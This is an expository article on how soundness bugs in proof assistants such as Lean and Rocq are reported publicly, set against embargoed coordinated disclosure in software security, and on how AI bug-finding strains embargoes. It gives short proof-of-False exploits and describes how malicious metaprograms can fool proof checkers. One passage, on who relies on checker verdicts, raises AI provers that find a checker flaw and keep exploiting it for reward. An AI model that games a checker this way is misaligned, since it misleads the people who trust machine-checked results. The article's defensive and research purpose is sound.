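# Public reporting versus embargoed disclosure of inconsistencies in proof assistants

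## What a proof of False is and how such bugs are reported

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical proofs in a formal language and checking them. The user states definitions and theorems and builds a proof of each theorem with the program's help. The program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of a fixed logic. The best-known systems are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and the HOL family. Mathematicians use them for arguments too long or intricate for a human referee, and engineers use them to prove that software meets its specification.

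The value of a machine-checked proof depends on the checking being correct. Occasionally someone finds a flaw that lets a proof assistant accept a contradiction, and then has to decide whom to tell. Proof assistant projects have mostly handled these reports publicly, while much of the software industry keeps a serious flaw private until a fix exists. This difference drew little attention when only a few specialists could find or use such flaws, but in 2026 AI systems began to do both.

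### The kernel and the proof of False

Lean's editor support, parser and proof-search tools contain a lot of code, any of which may have mistakes. Lean therefore checks every finished proof with its kernel, the part of a proof assistant on which trust in the system rests. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing a proof checker, describes Lean's kernel as a program with the minimum machinery for constructing and checking expressions in Lean's logic. The search tools may use any method, but they must produce a proof term, which is the whole proof written as one expression. The kernel computes which statement that term proves and compares it with the statement the user claimed. If the two agree, the theorem joins the environment, the store of accepted declarations that later proofs may use. As long as the kernel works correctly, a mistake in the search can waste the user's time but cannot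 produce a false theorem. Specialists call this arrangement the de Bruijn criterion.

Lean's logic contains a proposition called False, which by design has no proof. Its only rule is that anyone who holds a proof of False may conclude whatever they like. (To argue from a proof, one goes through the ways it could have come about. For False there are none, so there is nothing left to show.) A proof of False is an accepted proof of a contradiction, and getting from there to an arbitrary statement takes one more line:

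```lean
theorem oops : False := ...   -- whatever the bug lets through
theorem anything (P : Prop) : P := False.elim oops
```

The second line stays the same whether P is Fermat's Last Theorem or its negation, because it contains no mathematics about P. Since a proof of False can be turned into a proof of any statement this way, people who find a soundness bug, a fault that lets a checker accept a proof it should reject, usually demonstrate it by proving False. Earlier proofs that did not rely on the faulty behaviour are unaffected, and rechecking the library with the repaired kernel shows which ones those are.

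### Three kinds of fault

Pollack (1997) considers someone who receives computer files that supposedly contain a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The recipient already believes that the proof's logic is consistent, and Pollack asks what else they have to believe. The question separates trust in the logic from trust in the software, and either the logic or the software can be faulty.

If the logic itself were inconsistent, False would have a valid proof, and even a bug-free kernel would accept it. In Lean, this is the least likely source of a proof of False. *Lean4Lean*, a paper about a Lean checker written in Lean, cites an earlier proof that Lean's logic is consistent relative to ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, together with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, which are extra assumptions about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in Lean's logic would therefore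 imply one in a form of set theory that specialists have studied for decades. That proof is about the logic on paper, though, and does not rule out bugs in the code.

The second possibility is that the kernel implements a consistent logic incorrectly, for example by omitting a check or mishandling an unusual kind of definition. *Lean4Lean* also reports that nobody filed a soundness bug against the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history, though this may be partly because few people were trying to break it. By contrast, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the notes for an August 2026 release, lists five soundness fixes and a further change that may be one.

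A flaw outside the kernel can also make a bad proof look good even when the kernel works correctly. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gave a two-line example. The first line makes the plus sign between natural numbers mean multiplication, and the second proves "1 + 0 = 0" by direct computation. The kernel correctly verifies that one times zero is zero, but the reader sees a false statement marked as proved, and the official tools of the time did not catch it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a similar effect caused by a flaw in one of Lean's string functions, which put check marks beside a nonsensical proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4* mentions subtler tricks, such as lookalike Unicode characters or a changed definition so deep in the dependencies that no referee will read it.

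### What a malicious metaprogram can reach

A metaprogram is code that builds proofs or declarations and hands them directly to the kernel. Lean's everyday tactics are metaprograms, and when one has an ordinary bug, the kernel rejects the result. This protection does not necessarily extend to deliberate abuse. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the official guide to checking, calls a proof honest if its author is trying to produce a valid proof, even if it contains mistakes, and malicious if its code is designed to mislead the user or exploit bugs. The guide classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, regardless of intent.

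No metaprogram can change the logic, and if the logic were inconsistent, an ordinary proof could exploit that without any special code. But a metaprogram can trigger bugs in the kernel's implementation that ordinary users would not meet in years of work, because it can directly build malformed expressions that Lean's normal front end would never produce. One kernel bug from July 2026 could be exploited only by a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the notes for the release that fixed the bug, says that such a program already had "other, blunter, ways" to get bad proofs accepted.

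Those blunter ways lie outside the kernel. A metaprogram can use low-level functions to add a theorem to the environment without checking it, or change how Lean interprets a statement. In the discussion that Rute opened, Niels Voss pointed out that a metaprogram can also alter the command that lists a theorem's axioms. He added that because Lean files can run arbitrary code, a hostile file could install a virus that makes Lean accept certain proofs from then on. Any later checks on the same machine would be unreliable.

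### Independent checkers and comparator

The official guide arranges the available checks by strength, and each covers some of what the one before it misses.

| Check | What it establishes | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double check marks in the editor | The kernel accepted a proof of the statement as Lean interpreted it | Gaps in earlier theorems it relies on; extra axioms |
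| The `#print axioms` command | Which axioms the proof uses, including the one that stands in for a missing proof | Metaprograms that bypass Lean's handling of the kernel |
| lean4checker | The stored proofs pass when the kernel replays them | Deliberately corrupted proof files; a changed reading of the statement; kernel bugs |
| comparator | The proof matches a trusted statement and passes replay away from the code that built it | A wrong statement; an escape from the sandbox; bugs in every checker used |

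An independent checker is a separately written program that rechecks proofs exported from a proof assistant. Lean can write its declarations and proof terms to a plain data file, and nanoda, a checker written in Rust, can read that file and apply the rules of the logic without using any of Lean's code. The metaprogram that produced the proof does not run inside the checker, so it cannot tamper with the checker's process. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the user must still trust the logic, the checker's developers, the compiler for their language and probably a library for large numbers. The guide also explains that a user who runs several checkers has to trust only that they do not all share a soundness bug.

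Using two independently written checkers works well for honest proofs, because two teams seldom make the same mistake in the same place. It protects less against an adversary, who can exploit a different bug in each checker. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records that in July 2026 Ramana Kumar wrote a single proof that exploited one bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated one in nanoda.

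Lean's Kernel Arena, a public test site for proof checkers, gives some idea of how reliable the alternatives to the official kernel are. In late November 2026 it tested 36 entries, two of them builds of the official kernel, against 97 invalid proofs. Nine entries accepted at least one. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97, which is somewhat reassuring, but the tests cover only failures that someone has already thought of.

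Comparator is Lean's recommended tool for checking possibly dishonest proofs, which exports the proof and replays it outside the process that built it. The person who wants the theorem writes a challenge file with the statement and no proof, and the other party supplies a solution file. Lean's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, sets out what happens next:

1. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the code can touch, and exports the result.
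2. It confirms that every declaration used in the theorem's statement is the same in both files. Rute's redefined plus sign fails at this point.
3. It confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
4. It replays the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, if the user has switched this on, through nanoda as well.

The guarantee holds only if the user has not already compiled the solution elsewhere on the machine, the sandbox does not leak and the kernel is correct. With nanoda switched on, only one of the two kernels has to be correct. Kumar's proof shows that this condition must be taken literally, because two kernels with different bugs are both incorrect. Two of the five soundness fixes in Lean 4.33.0 were for bugs that affected comparator users who did not also run an external checker such as nanoda.

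No checker can determine whether the challenge file states the intended problem. The documentation describes a challenge to decide whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true, in which the solver defines the answer. A solver can define the answer as "the Riemann Hypothesis" and then validly prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself, so a person has to review answers of this kind.

### Who relies on the verdict

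Mathematicians now depend on checkers for results that no person could referee. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that even the printed proof would be far too long for anyone to check. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof a day later. They had run several independent checkers on an inert export, and two of those checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s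 most famous problem* concluded that the proof could be wrong only if all the programs had unnoticed bugs at the same time. The formal statement must also match what mathematicians mean by the Riemann Hypothesis, which is presumably why the organisations certified it separately.

People who verify software rely on the kernel in much the same way, and a kernel bug could affect running systems. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) describe work for the Ethereum Foundation in which tools translate production cryptographic code into Lean and AI systems write the correctness proofs. They wrote in May 2026 that AI output "cannot compromise soundness" because the Lean kernel checks every proof. That holds only if the kernel is sound, and the two July bugs had not yet been reported.

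Operators of proof bounties pay strangers whose proofs pass an automatic check. In October 2025, Shentu Chain (2025) announced OpenMath, a platform that rewards contributors with crypto tokens for proofs verified in Rocq. A soundness bug is therefore worth money to whoever finds it first. Lean's official guide lists proof marketplaces, high-reward competitions, and unaligned AI as the settings that call for the comparator tool.

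Laboratories that train or vet AI provers are in the most awkward position, because the checker's verdict determines the reward during training. In Rute's discussion, a participant called GasStationManager, who had built an early tool for judging untrusted proofs, argued that a model that finds an exploitable flaw by trial and error will keep using it, since it is rewarded for each theorem proved. This can happen without anyone intending the model to cheat. Rute proposed a single official tool strong enough for adversarial use. Chris Bailey doubted that it would suit everyone, because he thought a full replay made sense for a high-profile claim but was too slow for a training loop. If he is right, training may run on weaker checks than a laboratory would want for a published result. The stricter check is already used for evaluation, for example by Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalization,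 which verifies submissions with comparator.

### Two ways to report a bug

In a public report, the finder opens an issue on the project's tracker, or writes to its chat forum or mailing list, and includes a short example that anyone can run. On 10 October 2023, Carneiro (2023) posted a file of a few lines in *soundness bug*, a thread on the Lean community's public chat. The file read a random byte, got "true" from one evaluation and "false" from another, and combined the two into a proof of False. It worked about one time in four, so he advised readers to rerun it until it did. Two minutes later he suggested a fix. Readers of the thread therefore got the exploit and the proposed fix almost together, and could immediately test their own checkers against the exploit. Attackers could also use it for as long as users were running the old version.

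In a private report, the finder tells only the maintainers about the vulnerability and agrees with them on an embargo, a period in which only they and chosen parties know about it. The maintainers prepare a fix and release it on the agreed date with an advisory, which tells users which versions are affected and what to do. They usually also publish a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities issued by an authorised numbering body. Security researchers call this procedure coordinated disclosure. The finder may withhold the proof of concept, a working example of the exploit, until users have had time to upgrade. During the embargo, users continue to trust a checker that is known to be flawed, and someone else may find the same bug.

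## Embargoes in software security and the effect of AI on them

The group that knows about an embargoed bug grows in stages. At first it may include only the finder and one maintainer, and by the last week it may include the security teams of many Linux distributions. Each stage adds people who can help with the fix but could also leak the bug.

### From private report to public advisory

Sudo is a program on most Linux systems that lets permitted users run a command as root, the account with full control of the machine. Rich Mirch, a researcher at the security company Stratascale, found that versions released since June 2023 let any local user become root. Mirch (2025) gave the dates of the whole embargo in *Vulnerability advisory*.

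Mirch sent his report to Todd Miller, sudo's maintainer, on 1 April 2025. Miller acknowledged it two days later, after a reminder. On 7 April Mirch asked MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the CVE catalogue, for numbers for this bug and another he had found in sudo. MITRE assigned them the next day, so the name CVE-2025-32463 existed almost twelve weeks before the public had any description of the bug. MITRE did not need the details to assign a number, and under the rules in Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, reporters should tell it no more than it needs.

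Miller had a patch for the other bug within a week. This one took him until 9 June, and Mirch wrote four times in the meantime to ask for news. He tested the patch on 10 June and proposed a schedule for publication.

On 23 June the patch went to the distros list, a private mailing list for the security teams of Linux distributions and similar systems. Most people get sudo from a distribution, so a fix in Miller's own code does not reach them until the distributor builds and ships a new package. Members of the list may tell only colleagues who need to know to prepare the fix. They may not hint at the problem to customers or ship the fix early, even without an explanation. Red Hat's tracker entry for the bug, *CVE-2025-32463 sudo* (2025), dates from 24 June.

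The public learned of the vulnerability on 30 June, ninety days after the first report. Miller (2025) posted *CVE-2025-32463* to oss-security, a public mailing list, giving the affected versions, the CVE number and a description. Mirch published a full account the same day, including a working exploit. Administrators got the explanation and the exploit at the same time as attackers, so they had to install the update before anyone used the exploit against them.

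This was the start of the patch gap, the time between when a fix is published and when users run it. On 3 July a user wrote in Red Hat's tracker that current releases of Fedora, a popular Linux distribution, still contained a vulnerable sudo. The next day another user reported that the public exploit worked on his machine. On 29 September, according to the vulnerability database GCVE, the American cybersecurity agency CISA added the bug to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. The attacks may have begun earlier.

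### Who issues CVE numbers and severity scores

A CVE number is a shared name that lets maintainers, distributors and administrators know they are discussing the same bug. MITRE lets other organisations issue numbers too, usually for their own products. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, mediates between finders and vendors. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a vendor that can issue CVE numbers gets the first chance to assign one. CERT/CC assigns the number if no affected vendor can issue one, if the vendor declines, or if several vendors are involved and their responsibilities are unclear.

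Smaller open-source projects often use GitHub, the site that hosts their code, as the authority that assigns their CVE numbers. LF Decentralized Trust, a group of blockchain projects under the Linux Foundation, does this by default. Linux has a separate team for CVE numbers. *Security bugs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, does not require reporters to get a number, because waiting for one can delay the fix. (The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system and is unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel.) Several Lean and Rocq bugs have also received CVE numbers, but only after the bugs were public.

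The published record then passes to the National Vulnerability Database, as a flow chart from CERT/CC shows. The American government runs this catalogue, and its analysts have traditionally added a severity score between 0 and 10. They calculate the score with a standard formula, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, from factors such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, what privileges the attacker needs, and how much the attacker could read, alter or disable. Companies use the scores to decide what to patch first.

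The NVD reclassified 29,000 backlogged entries as "Not Scheduled" in May 2026, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, so a bug may now have a CVE number but no official score for a long time. A CVE number is also weak evidence that a bug matters. Špaček, Lexis and colleagues (2026), who maintain software that runs the internet's domain name system, joked in their talk *Brace for Upgrades* that CVE stands for "Curriculum Vitae Enhancer", because some finders collect numbers to advance their careers.

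### How long an embargo may last

The main published limits range from one week to four months, largely because they cover different parts of the process.

| Body | When the clock starts | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero | When the vendor receives the report | 90 days for a patch; details follow 30 days after the patch |
| CERT/CC | At the initial report | 45 days, with or without a patch |
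| linux-distros list | At the first message to the list | 14 days; under 7 preferred |
| Linux kernel security team | When a fix is ready for release | 7 days; 14 in exceptional cases |

Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, follows a *90+30 policy*. If a vendor patches a bug within 90 days, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so a bug patched on day 47 is published on day 77. If no patch exists by day 90, the team publishes the details then, unless the vendor has committed to releasing a patch within the next 14 days. For a bug that attackers are already using, the deadline is seven days instead of 90.

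Google Project Zero (2019) does not let vendors choose the disclosure date. According to its FAQ on the policy, Google's researchers had done so for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months, while some never came. Vendors have been much quicker with deadlines. By July 2025 the team had published 95 of 2,131 vulnerabilities without a patch, so vendors had fixed about 95.5 per cent in time. This rate probably overstates how well deadlines work in general, since the team concedes that some vendors prioritise its reports over others that have no deadline.

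The team added the extra 30 days in 2021 to give users time to install the patch (Willis, 2021). Willis (2025) conceded that fixes were still slow to reach people's devices. For example, a chip maker may fix its driver promptly, but phone manufacturers may take months to include the new version. Project Zero therefore began a trial in which it names the affected product and the deadline within about a week of each report, but gives no technical details. The 90-day deadline still applies. For example, the November 2026 edition of Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the trial's public list, shows a deadline of 28 January for the reports that Apple received on 30 October.

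CERT/CC chose a 45-day deadline because it thinks that is already hard for a large organisation to meet, and it doubts that a shorter one would produce patches faster. It shortens the period if there is evidence of attacks and extends it if the fix requires a change to a technical standard.

The linux-distros list, the companion to the list that received the sudo patch, allows much less time because a fix should exist before anyone writes to it. In *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again*, Alexander, one of the list's administrators, recommended bringing an issue there once the publication date is final, for example seven days ahead. Most reporters manage this. Openwall, which hosts the lists, recorded 44 embargoed reports between January and July 2025, with an average embargo of 7.2 days and a longest of 20.2 (Openwall, 2025). Embargoes sometimes exceed the limit. In early 2026,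 an embargo on flaws in AppArmor, a Linux security component, lasted 14.15 days while the participants waited for the patches to appear in the main Linux code (Openwall, 2026).

### The case for secrecy and the case against it

An embargo is useful if attackers need time to turn a description of a bug into an exploit, and if users can do more with a patch than with the description. The sudo bug met the second condition. Mirch found no workaround, so an administrator who heard about the bug in April could have done little except restrict access to the machine or remove sudo. Once there was a patch, administrators could fix the bug without understanding it.

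The same reasoning supports holding back the exploit after the bug is public. Openwall lets reporters delay publishing an exploit for up to 30 days, and suggests that the delay match how long they think someone else would need to write one. If AI reduces that time to an afternoon, this reasoning justifies hardly any delay.

Supporters of immediate publication, usually called full disclosure, point out that many bugs have workarounds. Users can switch off a feature or take a server offline, but only if they know to do so. Publication also puts pressure on maintainers. Google Project Zero reports that one vendor responded 40 per cent faster over a seven-year period and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. But the team kept each bug private until it was fixed or a deadline passed, so this is evidence for deadlines and does not show that publishing on the first day works better.

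Another argument against embargoes is that an attacker may already know about the bug, in which case an embargo keeps only the defenders uninformed. Project Zero cannot tell how often this has happened with the bugs it reported, but considers it common enough to take into account. It also found that sharing reports with third parties under embargo increased the risk of leaks, slowed the release of patches and led to inconsistent criteria for who was included.

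Secrecy can also make the fix worse. According to the Linux kernel documentation, most bugs are better handled in public, because a small closed group may overlook a legitimate use of the code and has fewer ways to test a patch.

Open-source projects have an additional difficulty because their code is public and the fix itself can reveal the bug. Google Project Zero treats a public source patch as roughly equivalent to disclosure, even if it isn't labelled as a security fix, because attackers read patches to find the bugs they fix. Openwall applies a similar rule, with narrow exceptions for Linux and for minor bugs in the download tool curl. In the debate over the linux-distros rules, a contributor signing as Jason argued that once the fix is in the public code, a later announcement mainly helps companies control their publicity.

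Project Zero also argues that publishing an unfixed bug does little harm in the short term, because turning one of its reports into a reliable attack takes considerable work, and anyone able to do it could probably find other bugs without help. This was reasonable when exploit writing required rare skills. Cheap AI assistance would weaken the argument, because the people who gain most from a published report are those who could not have found the bug themselves.

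### How often several people find the same bug

In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, started a discussion on oss-security titled *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. He was tempted to assume that anyone could rediscover a bug found with a large language model (LLM), and to stop embargoing such bugs altogether. He added that his projects' 90-day embargo procedure was "bursting at the seams" because of the number of reports (Stanley, 2026).

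Lang, who works on cryptography at Red Hat, replied that independent groups using LLMs were reporting the same issue to his team within the embargo period. In May, Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs were reported by more than one person. Linux kernel developers state in their documentation that several researchers using AI regularly find the same bug at once, often on the same day.

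These are maintainers' impressions, and none comes with a dataset. Bagnall does not separate AI-assisted reports from others in his figure of one third, and he gives no earlier rate for comparison.

Secrecy also causes some of the duplicate reports. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable* explains that people who write to Linux's private security list cannot see what others have sent. Maintainers spend their time pointing them to fixes merged weeks earlier. A report that arrives after the fix shows that the bug was easy to find, but not that an embargo would have failed.

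On the other hand, attackers do not report what they find, so duplicate reports miss the rediscoveries that matter most. An attacker who runs similar tools on the same code would probably find at least some of the same bugs. The testimony is good evidence that rediscovery within weeks is now common in heavily examined projects such as Linux and Samba. It is much weaker evidence about obscure software that few people have examined with AI.

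The number of reports has risen. The Internet Systems Consortium, which maintains the widely used domain name server BIND, put the rate at more than ten times historic levels in *Prepare for more frequent BIND security updates* (2026), counting both outside reports and findings from its own LLM analysis. Špaček and colleagues reported in May that BIND had eight CVEs in all of 2025 and already eleven in 2026. Its maintainers had examined 130 outside reports and had 20 more to go, along with 500 internal findings. Fewer than 10 per cent of the reported vulnerabilities were valid. Unbound, another domain name server, went from three CVEs in 2025 to eleven in the first months of 2026.

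An embargo is much harder to run with this many reports. For each one, someone has to reply to the finder, agree on a disclosure date, keep the discussion private and warn the distributors, and most of that work now goes into reports that turn out to be wrong.

### How quickly a patch becomes an exploit

The evidence on speed is weaker. Bagnall writes that LLMs make it easier to build an exploit from a patch or an announcement, but he gives no times. *Policy Pulse* reports a test of a related ability from the same spring, in which the UK AI Security Institute ran Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, on a simulated 32-step attack. The model completed every step in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few for a precise success rate, and the test did not measure how long a model takes to turn a newly published patch into an exploit.

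In late April 2026, Hyunwoo Kim found two Linux flaws, together known as Dirty Frag, that let an ordinary user become root. According to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), he reported them privately to the Linux maintainers on 29 and 30 April and submitted patches to the public mailing list for Linux networking. Anyone could read the proposed fixes there, although only a small group knew how serious the problem was.

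On 7 May Kim sent the details and his exploit to linux-distros. According to his timeline, quoted in the forum post *Dirty Frag Vulnerability Made Public Early* (2026), the embargo was to last five days, but he would publish immediately if a third party released an exploit first. A third party did so that same day, and Kim published everything after consulting the maintainers. The Record's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel hit by second major bug* (2026) quotes him as writing that "no patch or CVE exists". He presumably meant that users had nothing to install, since he had proposed patches himself.

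So about a week passed between the private report and a stranger's public exploit. The stranger may have worked from the proposed patches or found the flaw independently. According to The Record, nobody knows who it was, and there is no indication of whether they used AI. The case shows that an embargo offers little protection once a fix is public, but it doesn't show how much faster AI makes an attacker. None of these accounts justifies a figure of hours for ordinary software, even if many maintainers now plan as though it were true.

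Bagnall considers faster exploitation an argument for coordinating fixes, even if the details of the bug are no longer worth keeping secret. If attackers can turn the first distributor's patch into a usable exploit soon after its release, customers of slower distributors are exposed until their own update arrives. A short embargo lets all distributors release together.

### Shorter embargoes in 2026

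Several projects have changed their rules since then, mostly by shortening the embargo. CPANSec, the security group for Perl's public library archive, cut its default from 28 days to 14 after a meeting in April 2026. CPANSec (2026) explained that many security specialists consider bugs an AI can find effectively public already, so users need to know about them even if no fix exists. Some Perl authors objected. The limit is a recommendation, and CPANSec will extend it for maintainers who need more time.

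GNOME, which makes a desktop environment for Linux, shortened its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for reports received from 1 August 2026. Linuxiac's *GNOME Cuts Security Disclosure Deadline From 90 to 30 Days* (2026) attributes the change to the growing number of AI-generated reports. But the project's security coordinator had also noticed that maintainers usually either fixed a bug within three weeks or missed the 90-day deadline, so the extra two months achieved little. GNOME (2026) acknowledges that a shorter deadline would probably have been better even without AI.

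GNOME also had to deal with projects that ban AI-generated bug reports. The overwhelming majority of vulnerability reports now contain AI-generated text, so GNOME's coordinator no longer forwards reports to those projects' trackers. He closes each report and tells the maintainers that it exists.

Linux has made the most radical change. Linus Torvalds, who leads its development, told people who find a bug with AI that somebody else has probably found it too (quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, 2026). The Linux kernel documentation now requires them to treat any such bug as public. They may describe it openly on a mailing list, but should keep the method for triggering it off the list, mention that they have one, and send it privately if a maintainer asks.

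## Rocq: a public list of critical bugs and an AI search in March 2026

Rocq's developers handle an inconsistency much like any other bug. Whoever finds one usually opens an issue on the project's public GitHub page, often with the proof of False attached, and the developers discuss and fix it there. They also keep a list of the serious cases in the source repository, including some that are still unfixed. In early 2026 Tristan Stérin gave AI agents a list of past bugs and had them look for new ones.

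### The list and its fields

Coq's *critical-bugs.md* covers stable releases since version 8.0. (Coq became Rocq in 2025, and older files keep the old name.) The edition that shipped with version 8.20.0 has 56 entries: six for unfixed bugs, 49 for fixed ones, and one for a fixed bug that probably nobody could have exploited. Most entries follow roughly the same form. This one concerns arithmetic on 32-bit computers:

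| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | All three of the kernel's conversion machines |
| Versions affected | 8.10.0, 8.10.1 and 8.10.2 |
| Versions of coqchk affected | None |
| Found by | Soegtrop and Melquiond |
| Exploit | A test file in the repository |
| GitHub issue | 11321 |
| Risk | "critical, as any BigN computation on 32-bit architectures is wrong" |

Two further fields identify the change to the code that introduced the bug and the change that fixed it.

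The kernel often has to compute to check a proof, such as when it confirms that two expressions have the same value. Rocq has three programs for this, which its developers call conversion machines: a plain evaluator, a faster virtual machine, and one that compiles expressions to native machine code. BigN is a library for large whole numbers. In the affected releases, long multiplication gave wrong answers on 32-bit computers, so the kernel could accept a false equation between two numbers, which is enough to prove False.

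Coqchk is a standalone program that rechecks compiled proofs. About half of the entries mark it as unaffected, mostly because it has no virtual machine or native compiler. A user who rechecked everything with coqchk would therefore have avoided many of these bugs, but not all. In versions 8.11 to 8.18, for example, both Rocq and coqchk could treat a built-in operation as interchangeable with anything when they compared modules.

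The developers wrote the risk field with honest users in mind. A typical rating is "unlikely to be activated by chance". For one bug in coqchk, they put the risk at "none" because an attacker would have to craft a compiled file by hand. These ratings are sensible for someone who wants to know whether they might hit a bug by accident, but they are much less useful for judging the risk with an AI prover, which may try thousands of constructions that no person would write and keep the one that the checker accepts.

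Most of the finders were specialists who knew the code well. Gaëtan Gilbert, one of Rocq's developers, appears as a finder in 13 of the 56 entries. Another developer, Enrico Tassi, found a bug by running coqchk on a large mathematical library.

The record is incomplete. The edition of the Coq list that shipped with version 8.16.1 had 42 entries and was labelled preliminary in its heading. Some of the 14 later additions were old bugs that the developers had not yet written up, so the list's growth is a poor measure of how often people find new bugs. A few exploits have also disappeared. One entry gives the exploit as "lost?", and another has a note that somebody needs to find the example again.

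### Unfixed bugs and published exploits

One of the six unfixed bugs affects `Print Assumptions`, Rocq's counterpart to the Lean command that lists a theorem's axioms. Jason Gross found that the command can miss a disabled safety check. According to VulnCheck, a company that catalogues software vulnerabilities, an attacker could write a module that proves False by breaking the rules on universes, the levels that stop a type from containing itself. A later proof could then use that result through a parameter that Rocq copies into place, and `Print Assumptions` would show nothing suspicious.

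Rocq's developers rate the risk as moderate for users who do not run coqchk and as none for those who do, since coqchk rejects the file. The bug dates back to version 8.6, and the list still showed it as unfixed when VulnCheck published its advisory in August 2026. If the bug had been reported privately, users would not have learned of a complete workaround while it remained open. The exploit has also been public all that time, but it does not work against users who run coqchk as advised.

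Publishing a bug can also bring in more people to work out its extent. In the late 2010s, Gilbert found a flaw in template polymorphism, a feature that lets one definition, such as that of lists, work at many universe levels. Pierre-Marie Pédrot wrote an exploit for versions 8.5 to 8.9. Matthieu Sozeau found other ways to trigger the flaw, which Hugo Herbelin and Gross extended to version 8.4. The developers traced the underlying mistake to May 2006 and fixed it in August 2019. That November, Gilbert repaired a related hole that the first fix had missed. This is good evidence that the group found more than one person would have, but weaker evidence for public reporting, because they were mostly established Rocq developers who could have worked on the bug under an embargo.

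Simple bugs can be fixed within days of being reported. On 9 April 2014 Maxime Dénès posted a proof of False to the developers' mailing list. The proof used functions that refer to one another and produce possibly infinite objects. He fixed the development version the next day and four older versions the day after. His exploit is still in Coq's repository as *cofixpoint.v*, a test that passes only if the kernel rejects the definitions. Such tests stop an old bug from returning unnoticed, and they also form a public collection of worked exploits.

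In March 2015 a proof of False became an internet joke. Ecosyste.ms' *Falso*, a copy of the project's public description, presents the project as an implementation of the "Falso" proof system. The code exploited a bug in Coq's virtual machine, which confused the possible values of a type that had more than about 255 of them. The GitHub repository dates from 24 March, and its author linked to a discussion on Hacker News, a technology forum. Benjamin Grégoire's first fix is from 26 March. The bug had been in Coq since version 8.1, so some users who read the joke were running a version on which the proof worked.

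### The conflict with propositional extensionality

The most instructive early case took far longer because nobody was sure what the correct rule should be. It concerned recursive functions, which call themselves and which Rocq must ensure eventually stop. Otherwise, a function could be declared to return a proof of False and then call itself forever without ever returning one.

The kernel's guard checker prevents this. It accepts a recursive call only if the new argument is a piece of the old one. For example, a function on lists may call itself on the list without its first element, because repeating this step eventually empties the list.

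In 2013, users discovered that the guard checker conflicted with propositional extensionality, the principle that two propositions are equal if each implies the other. Rocq's logic does not include this principle, but users may add it as an axiom, and Coq's own library of sets relied on it. Coq's list credits the discovery to Schepler, Dénès and Azevedo de Amorim. A simplified version in Rocq looks like this:

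```coq
Inductive Box : Prop := wrap : (False -> Box) -> Box.

(* follows from propositional extensionality *)
Axiom same : (False -> Box) = Box.

Fixpoint loop (b : Box) : False :=
  match b with
  | wrap x => loop (cast same x)   (* x, converted to a Box *)
  end.
```

A Box contains a function that would turn a proof of False into another Box. Such a function is easy to write because there are no proofs of False to handle, so anyone can build a Box. The proposition "False implies Box" is true for the same reason. Two true propositions imply each other, so propositional extensionality makes Box and "False implies Box" equal.

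The function `loop` takes the contents, `x`, out of a Box, uses the equality to convert `x` into a Box, and calls itself on the result. The guard checker accepted this call because `x` was part of the original Box. But the converted Box may be as large as the original, so the recursion might never end. Since the kernel had accepted that `loop` returns a proof of False for every Box, applying it to any Box produced a contradiction.

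Without the axiom, the same idea proves only that propositional extensionality is false, and participants called it the anti-extensionality bug. The bug still affected anyone who had used the axiom. According to the list, Coq's library of sets had been inconsistent since its introduction in version 6.1, although nobody knew it.

The discussion took place on Coq-Club, the users' mailing list, and spread to the list for Agda, a related proof assistant. On 6 January 2014 Thorsten Altenkirch asked which bug people meant. Dénès (2014), in *newbie questions about homotopy theory & advantage of UF/Coq*, replied that the guard checker used the wrong criterion for a smaller argument in certain definitions by cases. He and his colleagues already had a patch. It was harder to block the contradiction without also rejecting useful functions on data whose types depend on values.

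He also wondered whether Agda had the problem, and less than two and a half hours later Dénès posted an Agda version that appeared to work. Dénès cautioned that he had added the equality as an axiom and did not know whether Agda's users already considered that axiom inconsistent.

A second contradiction followed in March, this time using coinductive types, whose values may be infinite, such as an endless stream of numbers. On 2 March, Abel (2014), in *Propositional extensionality*, translated Dénès's Coq example into Agda, though he said the Agda mechanism it exploited had never been sound. Dénès (2014), writing under the same title, replied within 45 minutes that the successful translation pointed to "more than just an implementation bug". He was not surprised, because the new contradiction mirrored the original one.

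Bruno Barras and Dénès committed the repair to Coq on 28 October 2014, almost ten months after Dénès mentioned the first patch. Most standard embargoes would have ended long before then. Secrecy would also have made the work harder, because the developers needed to know which legitimate definitions a stricter rule would break, and the people who wrote those definitions were on the mailing lists.

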